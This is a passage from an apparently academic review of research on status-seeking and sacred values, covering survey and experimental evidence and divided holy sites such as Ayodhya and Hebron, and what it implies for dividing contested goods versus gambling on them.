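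The evidence for these models is mixed. Competitors who are behind in a tournament take more risks, in sport and among fund managers, which fits the idea that the lower-ranked party has the most to gain from a gamble. But the models also predict more risk-taking in more equal societies, while comparisons between countries have found more of it in unequal ones. Tournament behaviour may also have little to do with a taste for rank. Prize money at a top tennis tournament rises steeply towards the final, so a player who cared only about money would have reason to gamble too.

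### What people choose when asked

In the best-known survey on relative standing, published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In the first, they would earn $50,000 a year and others would earn $25,000. In the second, they would earn $100,000 and others would earn $200,000. About half chose the first world, where they would have less money but more than others. Far fewer chose to be ahead of others when the question was about holidays.

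*Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024) found a lower figure in a larger sample. The survey asked 1,552 people in Germany a similar question and let them say that they had no preference. Only 32.8% preferred earning €3,000 a month when others earned €2,000 to earning €4,000 when others earned €6,000. More people chose the higher relative score than the higher absolute one for a child's IQ, but 16.4% chose the relatively better position for debt. People who said that they often compare themselves with others were more likely to choose the relatively better position for income, which suggests that the question measures concern for standing.

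Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, tried to separate two motives that these surveys combine. Some people may enjoy being richer than others even if nobody knows it, and some may want others to think they are rich. The researchers recruited 4,934 people in the United States for five experiments on incomes, school grades and car safety. In the income experiments, each option specified the respondent's income, the average income in the country and the income other people believed the respondent had.

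Their main estimates come from one experiment with 976 people. To get around people's reluctance to seem vain, they asked participants to predict which option most others would choose and paid a bonus for correct predictions. On average, the answers implied that people would give up 0.164% of their income to lower the average income of their peers by 1%. For someone earning $40,000, that means giving up about $650 to make everyone else 10% poorer. People would give up 0.259% to have others think their income was 1% higher. Private satisfaction at being richer mattered at most 19.3% as much as being seen as richer. The best estimate was that it did not matter at all.

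Preferences vary widely around the averages. Bottan and colleagues estimate that 58.6% of people prefer poorer peers and 41.4% prefer richer ones, perhaps because rich neighbours pay for better public services. In the experiments on grades and car safety, people on average wanted others to do well. The results also depend heavily on the method. When the researchers asked people directly about their own preferences, the average respondent wanted to be seen as poorer. The main estimates instead assume that people's predictions of others' choices reveal their own wishes, which may not be true.

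These numbers measure how much weight people give to the incomes of others, but they are weak evidence about curvature. In Solnick and Hemenway's question, the respondent earns more than others in the poorer world and less than others in the richer one, so the poorer world gives higher standing whether it is measured by difference, ratio, log ratio or rank. Bottan and colleagues assume that utility depends on the logarithms of the incomes, so their data could not show whether respondents' utility was convex. Under that assumption, someone picks the poorer world in the Harvard survey only if the weight on others' income is more than a third of the weight on their own, because others earn eight times as much in the richer world while the respondent earns only twice as much. The average weight of 0.164 is about half of that threshold. The typical person in these data cares somewhat about standing,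 and a minority cares a great deal.

Somewhat better evidence on the shape comes from *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being*, in which Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown analysed polls of more than 90,000 people in 109 countries. A person's rank in the national income distribution predicted how well they thought their life was going, with a difference of about one point on a ten-point scale between the lowest rank and the highest. Absolute income had no significant effect after controlling for rank, so the number of people earning more or less than someone mattered, but the size of the income gaps did not.

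The relationship between rank and life evaluation looked roughly linear. If utility had the same shape, a guaranteed place in the middle would be worth as much as a coin flip between the top and the bottom, and nobody would have a reason to gamble just to improve their rank. But answers to a survey question about well-being need not match people's attitudes to risk. The data are also observational, so happier people may earn more rather than the reverse. And a person's place among millions of strangers is different from a government's position against a single rival.

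Positional concerns also differ between countries, and it is hard to talk people out of them. Shigeoka and Yamada (2016), in *Income-comparison Attitudes in the US and the UK*, surveyed about 4,500 people in each country and found that the British compared incomes more. They then told some respondents that such comparisons may stop people from becoming happier as they get richer. This did not change how much the Americans compared incomes, but it led the British to do so even more, perhaps because they had learned that other people did it too.

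An agreement can still help people who care about standing, by sparing them time and money they would spend competing for it. In *Keeping Up by Working More*, Obst (2025) asked German university students to choose between €4,000 more a year and five fewer working hours a week for an imagined future relative. When half of the relative's peers were going to take the money, 47% of the students chose it. When the choice applied to the relative and all the peers together, so that nobody could get ahead, 36% did. Some of the students would have the relative work longer just to avoid falling behind, and would prefer a rule that let everyone work less. Two governments in an arms race could gain from a limit on weapons for the same reason, even if each cared a great deal about its rank.

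### Many hierarchies

One reply to the whole argument is that people need not compete in the same ranking. Nozick thought that a society could best avoid widespread differences in self-esteem if its members disagreed about which qualities matter. A mediocre accountant may be the best chess player in town. If 100 people have one ranking, only ten of them are in the top tenth, but if they have twenty unrelated rankings, each person has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of being in the top tenth of at least one.

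This calculation assumes that the rankings are unrelated and that people care about the ones they do well in. The definition of status in *Social status and economic performance* (1998), a survey of the economic literature, casts doubt on this. Under that definition, status can explain behaviour because members of a society largely agree about who ranks above whom. If the chess player's neighbours care only about income, being good at chess will bring little status. The German survey also suggests some agreement, since income and children's IQ drew many more positional answers than debt did.

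Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues provide an indirect test. If people can find standing in several places, income rank should matter less where there are more clubs, charities and communities to belong to. They found that the link between income rank and well-being was about 80% weaker in the countries with the most civic engagement than in those with the least. It was also about three times as strong in the most materialistic countries as in the least materialistic. This is what the reply predicts, but people in societies with strong communities may instead care less about standing of any kind. The researchers did not count hierarchies or ask people which ones mattered to them.

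With only two parties, the reply works if they disagree about which contest matters most. Suppose two governments each put 80% of the weight on one contest and 20% on another. If one cares most about trade and the other about science, each can lead in the contest it cares about most and get 0.8, while a 50/50 lottery for both contests would give each an expected 0.5. If both care most about trade, the leader in trade gets 0.8 and the other gets 0.2, so their interests are zero-sum again.

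The finding that people care mostly about how others see them suggests another possibility, that two governments can each tell their own citizens they came first. This works only while the two audiences do not compare these claims or dispute the rankings. In the space race, the Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into orbit, and the United States put the first people on the Moon, so each could point to a list on which it led. In January 1961, John F. Kennedy's advisers recommended that the United States play down human spaceflight, where the Soviet Union led, and stress its other work in space. But after the first Soviet cosmonaut reached orbit that April, Kennedy chose to race for the Moon, at a cost of about $25 billion.

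## Sacred values: the case that no trade is acceptable

Sacred values rule out the kind of argument that Kennedy's officials could have about whether being first to the Moon was worth $25 billion. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) write in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* that a moral community treats such a value as infinitely important, and so forbids its members even to compare it with ordinary goods. The value need not be religious. Their examples include a fundamentalist's faith in God, a social democrat's belief in racial equality and a libertarian's belief in individual autonomy.

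Tetlock and colleagues argue that making the comparison already does damage: "to compare is to destroy". On this view, a mother who works out how much money she would accept for her child has stopped acting as a mother, even if she then refuses every offer.

In one of their experiments, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager who could spend $1 million on either a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old, or equipment and salaries. On a scale from 1 to 7, readers' outrage averaged 5.4 when Robert kept the money for the hospital and about 2.5 when he saved Johnny. Outrage was also higher when Robert saved Johnny after long thought (3.4) than when he did so at once (1.5).

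Other readers got a version in which two sick boys needed the same liver. Tetlock and colleagues call this a tragic trade-off, because both options are sacred. Readers were about equally outraged whichever boy Robert saved, and less outraged when he took a long time to decide. People who object to weighing a life against money still seem to expect a careful decision when two lives are at stake.

A community's politics affects which trades it forbids. In another of the experiments, 127 students from campus political groups judged transactions such as buying votes, body organs and adoption rights. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but libertarians hardly minded. So one side can make an offer in good faith that the other finds insulting.

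### Rules about acts

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, suggest that the values people refuse to trade off come from rules about what one may do. People who hold such values care about taking part in a transaction as well as about its consequences. If that is right, they should pay little attention to the number of violations and a lot to their own role in them. They should also feel a moral obligation, get angry at the thought of a trade and deny that any trade is necessary. In five studies, Baron and Spranca found that each of these was associated with resistance to trade-offs.

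One of their questions concerned shares in a company that does something the respondent opposes. The respondent can buy the last share of a special offer, and if they don't, someone else will. Buying it doesn't affect the price or the company. Someone who cares only about results has no reason to refuse, but someone who follows a rule against taking part has one.

A person can obey a hundred absolute prohibitions at once by doing nothing, but an absolute duty to save every endangered species would take all of their time and money. Baron and Ritov (2009), in *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments*, argue that absolute duties are rare for this reason. But Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that in environmental scenarios, people with protected values were more likely to feel obliged to act than forbidden to.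 The disagreement matters for bargaining because people can obey a prohibition within a small territory of their own, but a duty to prevent something also applies to what happens outside it.

### Putting one thing before everything else

A lexical ordering compares options by the most important good and uses the next good only to break ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then by their second. Someone who ranks a holy city ahead of money, for example, prefers a deal that gives them slightly more of the city, however much money another deal offers. Money affects their choice only when two deals give them the same amount of the city.

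No single utility scale can represent such preferences. If one did, then for any given amount of the city, sums of money from zero to a billion dollars would take up an interval of the scale, and the intervals for different amounts of the city would not overlap. Since the amount of the city can vary continuously, there would be as many intervals as points on a line. But every interval contains at least one fraction, and there are fewer fractions than points on a line, because the fractions can be listed in a sequence and the points cannot. The usual remedy is to keep two scales and compare options by expected utility on the first, using the second only to break ties.

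Such an ordering would make some decisions easy, since there would be nothing to weigh. In *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, Hanselmann and Tanner ran two experiments and found that how hard people thought a choice was and how bad they felt about it followed different patterns. A request to sell something sacred can be upsetting but easy to answer.

A lexical ordering ranks the city above any amount of money but leaves open how half the city compares with all of it, so a part need not be worth little. Suppose a group puts the protection of a forest before everything else and counts every hectare equally. It would refuse a billion dollars for one hectare, but its commitment to the forest would give it no reason to gamble. Half the forest for certain and an even chance of all or nothing protect the same expected area, so the group would choose whichever came with more money.

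The ordering does rule out compensation. When two principals have utilities so convex that no division satisfies both, one can still take everything and pay the other, provided both also care about money. A principal that puts its share before money will not accept the payment, and it will give up any amount of money for slightly better odds. The group that counts hectares would choose a 51% chance of the whole forest with no money over half the forest plus a fortune.

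### When one violation is as bad as a hundred

The psychology of sacred values gives a more direct reason to think that partial implementation is worth little. *What's bad is easy*, a paper on taboo values, illustrates insensitivity to quantity with the view that one abortion is as bad as 100. Someone who thinks this about the world as a whole would see no gain in an agreement that halves the number of abortions, and would prefer any chance of a complete ban to a partial ban.

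Few people may be so indifferent to numbers, but milder indifference has a similar effect. If a share s of the world keeps the rule, a fraction 1 − s of the violations remains. Suppose sixteen times as many violations are only twice as bad, so the harm grows with the fourth root of their number. The utility of the share is then 1 − (1 − s)^¼, which is convex. A guaranteed half of the world is worth only 0.16 times as much as the whole, because most of the harm remains.

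The evidence that people with sacred values are indifferent to the number of violations is mixed. In 1996, Lim and Baron gave more than 200 students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States a questionnaire about twenty actions, such as exporting toxic waste to poorer countries and fishing in a way that kills dolphins painfully. Students who said an action should not be allowed under any circumstances had a protected value about it. On average, 36% of them agreed that the action is worse if twice as many people do it, compared with 50% of the students who opposed an action but would allow it for a great enough benefit. The difference is in the expected direction, but half of the second group did not agree either, so the question may be a poor measure of how much numbers matter to people. *Protected values and omission bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1999) found only a weak tendency for people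 with protected values to ignore how many acts were involved.

The wording of the question can even reverse the result. Bartels and Medin, in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, told 74 students about a dam that threatens 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save them but kill off some species downstream. Half the students named the largest number of species they would lose downstream to save the 20. The more protected values these students held, the smaller the loss they would accept (a correlation of −0.57), and some would not cause a single extinction to prevent 20. The other half were asked whether they would open the dam at each of a series of losses, from 2 species to 18. Among them, students with more protected values accepted larger losses (a correlation of 0.38), as one would expect of people who care more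 about fish.

Bartels and Medin think that the first format makes people ask whether they may act at all, while the second assumes that some trade will happen. They compare this to an owner who is reluctant to sell an heirloom at any price but, on deciding to sell, may feel they owe it to the heirloom to get the best price. The reversal rests on one small sample of students, and the highest and lowest answers could come from a fixed view about whether to act that has nothing to do with numbers. Still, the result suggests that all-or-nothing utility may describe how people answer the question "would you allow this?" better than how they value the outcomes.

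### "I must not" and "nobody may"

In 1776 the Quakers of Philadelphia made owning slaves grounds for expulsion. The rule bound only Quakers, so they could follow it completely while their neighbours went on buying people. By 1790 Quakers were petitioning Congress to end the slave trade, which they could not achieve through their own conduct alone.

Two people might both call a rule sacred and refuse to trade it for money, yet reach opposite conclusions about a guaranteed split of territory. Someone whose rule is "I must not do this" needs only enough room to obey it. If 5% of the territory provides that, then 5% is worth as much to them as 100%, and a lottery would put that at risk. Someone whose rule is "this must not be done anywhere" is satisfied only when every violation stops. If they are also indifferent to the number of violations, any share short of the whole is worth nothing to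 them.

Many people care both about keeping a rule themselves and about nobody breaking it. Suppose keeping the rule oneself has a weight of 0.6 and the complete absence of violations has a weight of 0.4. Any guaranteed partial share then has a utility of 0.6, so a split is better for a principal whose claim gives it less than a 60% chance of winning a lottery, and the lottery is better for one with a higher chance. This assumes that a principal that loses the lottery has to break its own rule. If the winner would leave the losers free to obey it, they keep the 0.6 either way, and the lottery adds a chance of the remaining 0.4. A split therefore mainly protects such people against coercion.

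| What the holder objects to | Share of 10% | Share of 50% | Share of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each violation, counted separately | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Violations, with sixteen times as many only twice as bad | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Any violation anywhere, however few | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breaking the rule oneself | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Breaking it oneself (weight 0.6) and any violation anywhere (weight 0.4) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
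| *Proportional lottery* | *0.10* | *0.50* | *0.90* |

In Lim and Baron's questionnaire, the two demands often occurred together. Among students with a protected value about an action, 84% said it was wrong to own any investment in a company or government that does it, which is a rule about one's own involvement. But 87% also said the action would be wrong even in a country where everyone thought it was fine, and 83% said people have an obligation to try to stop it. Among ordinary opponents, the figures were 51%, 62% and 58%.

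These answers support the universal reading, but the method partly explains them. Lim and Baron identified protected values by asking what public rules should allow, so people whose scruples concern only their own conduct would have tended to answer differently. Someone can also think an action is wrong everywhere without finding it intolerable wherever it happens. Americans with protected values were less likely than the Asian students to say that others must try to stop the action, and some strongly condemned it but considered it a private matter. Lim and Baron suggest that this attitude may help a society stay stable despite deep moral disagreement.

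Baron has since taken a more pessimistic view. In Baron's *Value Analysis of Political Behavior*, "moralistic" goals are those that people try to impose on others regardless of the others' true interests, and protected values often take this form. People with such goals resemble Nozick's imperialistic utopians and gain the least from a territorial split.

Agreements also pose a difficulty for someone whose rule covers only their own conduct, because signing one is something they do. A Quaker who owned no slaves might refuse to sign a treaty that permitted slavery in the other half of the country. If a foreign power imposed the same division, the outcome would be identical, but the Quaker would have done nothing wrong. Innocent X objected to the negotiators at Westphalia partly on these grounds. The same scruple could stop someone from agreeing to a lottery, because the agreement would permit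 the wrong if the other side won.

### Money, peace and apologies

The best-known evidence on how sacred values affect negotiations comes from the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

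All the participants in the study opposed the compromises, but only some, whom the researchers call moral absolutists, ruled them out however great the benefit to their people. Among the settlers, 46% thought it was never permissible to give up part of the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54% thought it was never permissible to compromise on both Jerusalem and the right of return, the claim of Palestinian refugees to go back to their former homes in what is now Israel. Over 80% of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

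The researchers randomly assigned a third of the participants to read a hypothetical peace deal that broke a sacred commitment, a third to read the same deal with an added benefit, and a third to read the same deal with a symbolic concession by the other side. Each group had two sets of deals.

| Group | Plain deal | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first set | Two states, with the Palestinian one in 99% of the West Bank and Gaza. Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel. | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years. | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for all wrongs done to them. |
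| Students, second set | Two states. Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years. | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank. |
| Settlers, first set | Two states. Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees. | The United States gives Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years. | Palestinians give up their sacred claim to a right of return. |
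| Settlers, second set | Two states, with the Palestinian one in 99% of the West Bank and Gaza. Israel recognises the right of return as historically legitimate but takes in no refugees. | Israelis live in peace and prosperity, free of the threat of war or terrorism. | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel. |
| Refugees, first set | Two states. Palestinians give up the right of return. | The United States and the European Union give Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years. | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank. |
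| Refugees, second set | Two states. Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and refugees may settle only in Palestine. | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity, free of Israeli violence. | Israel symbolically recognises the right of return as historically legitimate. |

People who were not absolutists were less angry and less supportive of violence when a deal included an added benefit, as an economist would expect. Absolutists were angrier at a deal that came with money or a peaceful life than at the same deal without it, and more supportive of violent opposition. This happened among settlers, students and refugees. The money came from the adversary in the students' deals but from third parties in the others, so anger at being bribed by an enemy can't be the whole explanation.

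The symbolic concession reduced absolutists' anger in all three groups. Among the students, it roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. Among the settlers, it cut the odds of intense support for a violent response by three quarters. Among the refugees, it roughly halved the odds of feeling joy on hearing of a suicide attack. The results for violence were less uniform than those for anger, and one violence result for the settlers fell just short of conventional statistical significance.

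Ginges and colleagues report that the concessions did not seem to make participants more confident that a deal would lead to peace. This is evidence against a practical explanation, in which Israelis, for example, value a Palestinian renunciation of the right of return because they expect it to make the border, and so their share, more secure. Each concession also gave up something that the plain deal had already settled in practice. The settlers' first deal, for instance, already excluded the return that Palestinians would renounce.

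The deals in these experiments were hypothetical, though they resembled proposals in the region's politics. The experiments randomly assigned which deal each participant read but not who was an absolutist, so absolutists may differ from their neighbours in other ways, such as how much they distrust the enemy. A symbolic concession also made opponents less angry, but this doesn't show that they would agree to the deal.

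For choosing between a split and a lottery, the main gap in the evidence is that the researchers never varied the size of the share. The first deal presented to settlers left Israel 1% of the West Bank, and nobody asked whether keeping half would have been half as good as keeping all of it. The results show that money cannot make up for losing part of something sacred, but they don't show how much the remaining part is worth.

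### Later field studies

Other field studies also found that material offers backfire. *Religion, group threat and sacred values* (Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues, 2012) lists half a dozen besides the 2007 experiments. Most of the populations studied live with a violent conflict. Atran's overview (Library of Social Science, 2016) refers to interviews, experiments and surveys with Palestinians, Israelis, Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians.

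The Iranian studies concern the country's nuclear programme. According to E-International Relations, one from 2010 found that people who saw the programme as a sacred right were more violently opposed to a deal to give it up when the deal included economic aid or lighter sanctions. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* notes that the programme was a recent issue with no long religious history. Things other than ancient holy sites can therefore become impossible to trade.

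*Psychology out of the Laboratory* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2011) reports another survey, which asked a representative sample of Palestinians whether a family could acceptably receive money after a relative died as a "martyr". The sum varied from 10,000 to 1 million Jordanian dinars, and the larger it was, the less acceptable people found it. People who disapproved of suicide attacks answered in the same way as those who approved. Perhaps people thought it greedier to accept a larger payment, which would explain the result without a sacred value. The paper also quotes Farhin, an Indonesian militant, who was asked whether a martyr who kills a hundred enemies deserves more than one who kills ten. Farhin answered that "numbers don't matter" if the intention is pure.

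People with sacred values also seem harder to persuade. Sheikh, Ginges and Atran, in *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*, found that Palestinians who regarded the central issues of the conflict as sacred were less open to social influence than those who did not.

All of the studies that Sheikh and colleagues cite for the backfire effect have Ginges, Atran or Medin among their authors. Agreement among them is therefore weaker support than the same results from unconnected teams would be. The most common objection, that refusing imaginary money is easy, has a partial answer. Sheikh and colleagues used a questionnaire that asks whether any sum would persuade a person to change sides on an issue. In earlier work with it, the answers strongly predicted whether people would auction off their position for real money. (How far absolute claims survive a higher price or a different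 question is a separate dispute.)

### Two divided holy places

Courts and armies have sometimes divided sacred sites, and these cases come closer to testing what a part is worth. In the northern Indian city of Ayodhya, a sixteenth-century mosque stood on a spot that many Hindus believe to be the birthplace of the god Ram. British officials put up a railing in the 1850s, and Muslims prayed inside the mosque while Hindus worshipped in the outer courtyard. The division lasted, with many quarrels, until 1949, when a group placed idols of Ram inside the mosque one night and the authorities closed it to Muslim worship. In December 1992 a Hindu crowd tore the building down, and about 2,000 people died in the riots that followed.

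In 2010 a regional high court voted two to one to divide ownership of the 2.77 acres. It awarded a third each to the Sunni Waqf Board, which manages Muslim endowments, to a Hindu religious order, and to Ram himself, whom Indian law treats as a legal person. Ram's third included the ground beneath the mosque's central dome, his supposed birthplace. All three parties appealed. In 2011 the Supreme Court suspended the ruling, remarking that nobody had asked for a partition.

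In 2019 five Supreme Court judges unanimously gave the whole site to a trust that would build a temple, and ordered the government to give the Sunni board five acres elsewhere in Ayodhya. They held that the three-way division was legally unsound and would not have brought lasting peace. The politician Asaduddin Owaisi called the five acres charity and urged Muslims to reject them, but the Sunni board accepted them and did not ask the court to reconsider. The temple opened in January 2024.

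The parties might have appealed even if a third of the holy place was worth exactly a third of the whole to them, because an appeal was cheap and each had some hope of winning everything. So the appeals don't show that a third was worth nothing to any of them. The appeal by Ram's representatives is more informative, because they had already won the birthplace itself. They cared about something beyond access to the spot, whether that was room for a large temple or the absence of a mosque beside it.

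The high court's division also gave each side land, although the dispute was partly about recognition. In 2007, Sonya Sachdeva and other researchers had tested possible settlements on Hindus and Muslims in and around Ayodhya. According to DNA India's *In a sacred tug of war*, participants, especially the Hindus, accepted symbolic trade-offs more readily than taboo ones, while the Muslims seemed more willing to give up the land as part of a wider exchange.

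A partition has lasted at a shared holy site in Hebron, in the West Bank. Jews and Muslims both revere the building as the tomb of Abraham and his family. The city's Muslim rulers kept Jews out of the interior for about 700 years, until Israel captured the city in 1967. Both groups then used the building until February 1994, when Baruch Goldstein, an Israeli settler, shot and killed 29 Muslims at prayer. An Israeli commission of inquiry recommended separating the worshippers. Since then each community has had its own entrance and halls, and each has the whole building to itself on ten days a year.

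This arrangement suits a duty such as "we must pray at Abraham's tomb", which a community can fulfil in half a building. It does not satisfy a believer who thinks the other religion's worship defiles the place, and many Palestinians resent it as a loss that followed the murder of their own people. The division did not depend on either community's consent, and neither had to declare that the other was entitled to its half. Israeli soldiers enforce it.

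## The reply that absolute claims bend

People who say that no sum of money is worth a human life will still cross a busy road to collect a cheque. Baron and Leshner (2000) use this kind of example in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* to question whether people mean their absolute claims. Anyone who gave saving lives infinite weight would have nothing left to spend on anything else, and anyone with two such values could not choose between them. In practice, people and governments divide limited money among many things they call priceless. Gibson, in *Making Sense of the Sacred*, quotes the negotiation scholar Leigh Thompson, who wrote in 1998 that truly sacred values cannot exist because everyone "has their price".

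If that is right, a principal that calls half of its goal worthless may find half acceptable once someone offers it. But a principal can be willing to sell its whole goal without placing much value on part of it. A group might sell its claim to a whole forest for a billion dollars and still see little point in half a forest. Evidence that absolute claims bend therefore weakens the case for a lottery only if it also bears on how much the principal values a share.

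### Pressing people on their absolutes

Baron and Leshner ran seven small experiments, mostly with students. In one, Leshner interviewed 50 students about thirteen actions, such as buying clothes made by young children. In 57% of cases they called the action unacceptable however great the benefits. Leshner then asked them to think of benefits that might justify it. They thought of some for about half of these actions but withdrew only about 10% of their absolute answers.

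In an experiment with 63 people and eight kinds of harm, some participants had to imagine a benefit great enough to justify particular harms. The proportion of those harms that they called unacceptable however great the benefit fell from 48% to 34%. For harms they had not been asked to reconsider, the proportion was 46% before and 47% after. So thinking of an exception can weaken an absolute claim without weakening the person's other absolute claims. But the researchers had told participants in the instructions that people could perhaps imagine such benefits if they tried, which hinted at the desired answer.

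When people with an absolute value thought of an exception, 20 of the 33 exceptions exchanged like for like, for example one species for several others. Only nine exchanged the protected thing for a different good.

Baron and Leshner also asked 52 people to imagine that they were the US president and had to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief and the protection of endangered species. In about two thirds of the cases where participants regarded both programmes as protected, they did not think it immoral to cut either. They wanted to give one programme priority in 53% of these conflicts and to take something from both in 35%. The figures for ordinary values were similar (57% and 45%). Participants who spread the cuts seem to think that most of a protected programme is worth having. Those who sacrificed one programme may think so too, but have cared more about the other.

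The most direct challenge to absolute claims came from an experiment that varied the risk. Forty-nine people decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. Its possible benefits ranged from cheaper wheat in the United States to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, and its possible harms ranged from an upset stomach for one eater in a million to the extinction of several species. Baron and Leshner counted a value as protected if the participant said the wheat was acceptable only if it caused no harm at all, or was unacceptable even then. The table shows how often people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

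| Chance of the harm | Protected values | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 43% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 34% |

Someone who accepts a one-in-ten-million chance of a harm in return for a certain benefit treats the harm as at most ten million times as important as the benefit. That weight is enormous but finite, since with an infinite weight no chance would be small enough to accept. However, as Baron and Leshner acknowledge, people may round such a tiny chance down to zero. In 57% of the protected cases, people refused even a chance that small. Some absolute answers look careless, though, because participants also gave them in 11% of cases where the worst outcome was an upset stomach.

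Another experiment varied both the probability of violations and their number, from one extinction or one act of discrimination to 125. People with protected values approved fewer actions as the number rose, and it affected them about as much as people with ordinary values. This is evidence against the indifference to numbers that would make a partial agreement worthless. But only 29 people held both kinds of value, and they saw all the combinations in one table, where the software rejected higher ratings for worse cases. Like Bartels and Medin's series of possible losses, this format encourages people to grade outcomes they might otherwise refuse to compare.

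In Baron and Leshner's data, most absolute answers did not change when challenged, but a substantial minority did. This supports a more modest claim than their description of protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held".

### Calling a trade by another name

In a 2003 article excerpted in Then Do Better's *Taboo Cognition, Tetlock*, Tetlock reports that people who are outraged by a taboo trade-off often go along with it once somebody describes it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred things. The hospital manager who angered Tetlock's readers by weighing a child's life against a million dollars might have avoided the taboo by explaining that the money would save other patients, because the choice would then have been between lives.

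Answering people's objections changes only some minds. A survey that Tetlock (2000) describes in *Coping With Trade-Offs* asked about markets in human organs and in babies for adoption. According to *Tetlock and Taboo*, on the blog Bet On It, 90% of respondents opposed them, mostly because they thought the rich would get the organs and babies while desperate people sold them. The researchers then asked respondents to suppose that the poor had vouchers, that everyone had a high guaranteed income and that every other method had failed. About 60% were still opposed, so only a third of the opponents had objected to the conditions rather than to the markets themselves.

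What is lost by refusing a trade-off may matter more than the wording. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values*, note that most research on sacred values involves low stakes. They argue that deference to these values must decline as the stakes rise, because nobody can "write blank checks" for every sacred cause. Decisions then imply prices that nobody states. Whatever its ministers say, a government that turns down a $50 million safety barrier expected to save five lives has valued a life at less than $10 million.

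Pseudo-sacred values are ones that people call sacred but trade when they have to. Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues looked for them in a role-play with 212 business students, reported in *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations* (2009). One student in each pair represented a lumber company that had bought the right to log four groves, and the other represented a Native American tribe that held the land sacred. They negotiated over how many groves to log, how to log them and how many schools the company would pay for. If they failed to agree, a court would decide. Before negotiating, half the students wrote passionately about the principles at stake, and the rest wrote about how they would approach the talks.

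Going to court was in effect a gamble on winning the whole, with legal costs. In some pairs each side believed it had a 75% chance of winning, and in others only 25%. Among the confident pairs, 21% of those who had written about principles failed to agree, against 4% of the others (roughly five pairs against one). When both sides thought they would probably lose, every pair that had written about principles reached a deal. Someone who valued only the whole would have gone to court even at 25%, but these students held out on principle only when they expected to win.

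But they were playing roles, and their instructions included a score sheet. The tribe lost 800 points for each clear-cut grove and gained 400 for each school, so two schools exactly offset one sacred grove. Because the loss per grove was constant, the tribe's utility was linear by design. The experiment shows how talk of principle affects bargaining, but it can't show that people would sell land that was sacred to them.

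### Keeping the value and changing what it requires

In February and March 2007 the anthropologist Scott Atran, the political scientist Robert Axelrod and their colleague Richard Davis put hypothetical deals to Israeli and Palestinian leaders. Their paper, *Sacred barriers to conflict resolution* (2007), draws on 14 interviewees who approved their statements for citation. Like the absolutists among the settlers, refugees and students, the leaders rejected a deal more firmly when it came with money and were more open to it when it came with a symbolic concession.

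But the leaders treated the concession on principle as a starting point for discussing material terms. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, said that no amount of American aid could replace the right of return, and that an Israeli apology would be important but not enough, because Palestinians had also lost houses and land. Benjamin Netanyahu, then leader of the opposition, was willing to consider a Palestinian state if all the main factions recognised the Jewish people's right to a state of their own. He then asked for changes to Palestinian textbooks and for a border that kept the main airport out of range of shoulder-fired missiles.

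Atran and Axelrod (2008) argue in *Reframing Sacred Values* that absolute claims can bend because sacred values are vague. People rarely give up a sacred value, but negotiators can work on how they interpret what it requires in a particular case. In 1945 the United States insisted on Japan's unconditional surrender, and the Japanese government insisted on keeping the emperor. The Americans let him keep his title and his liberty and still called the surrender unconditional. Atran and Axelrod think something similar might be possible for Jerusalem, if Palestinians came to understand the holy city as its Arab suburbs and part of the Temple Mount.

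Leaders can also put off a sacred goal without renouncing it. David Ben-Gurion accepted a partition of Palestine that left Jerusalem and historical Judea outside the Jewish state, because he wanted a state more urgently. He meant the delay to be temporary, but late in life he argued against settling the West Bank and Gaza. Abraham Lincoln was willing to postpone emancipation to save the Union. Both men put one sacred value ahead of another rather than trading it for money.

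Hamas's offers of a *hudna*, a fixed-term truce, worked the same way. Its founder, Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, proposed ten years in return for a state in the West Bank and Gaza, and at other times spoke of a truce renewable for thirty, forty or a hundred years, always without recognising Israel. An adviser to the Palestinian prime minister told Atran and Axelrod that the truce could in principle be renewed without limit.

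A movement that wants a whole territory and sees no value in a part of it can still find a truce attractive. Suppose it thinks it has a 40% chance of winning the whole territory by fighting now, and a 50% chance of getting it later if it accepts a truce. It will then take the truce. But its hope of getting everything later makes the neighbour's share less secure, so the neighbour has reason to value the truce less. Many Israelis suspected that a hudna, or truce, would be cover for military preparation. In October 2023 Hamas led an attack that killed about 1,200 people in Israel, and the war that followed killed tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza.

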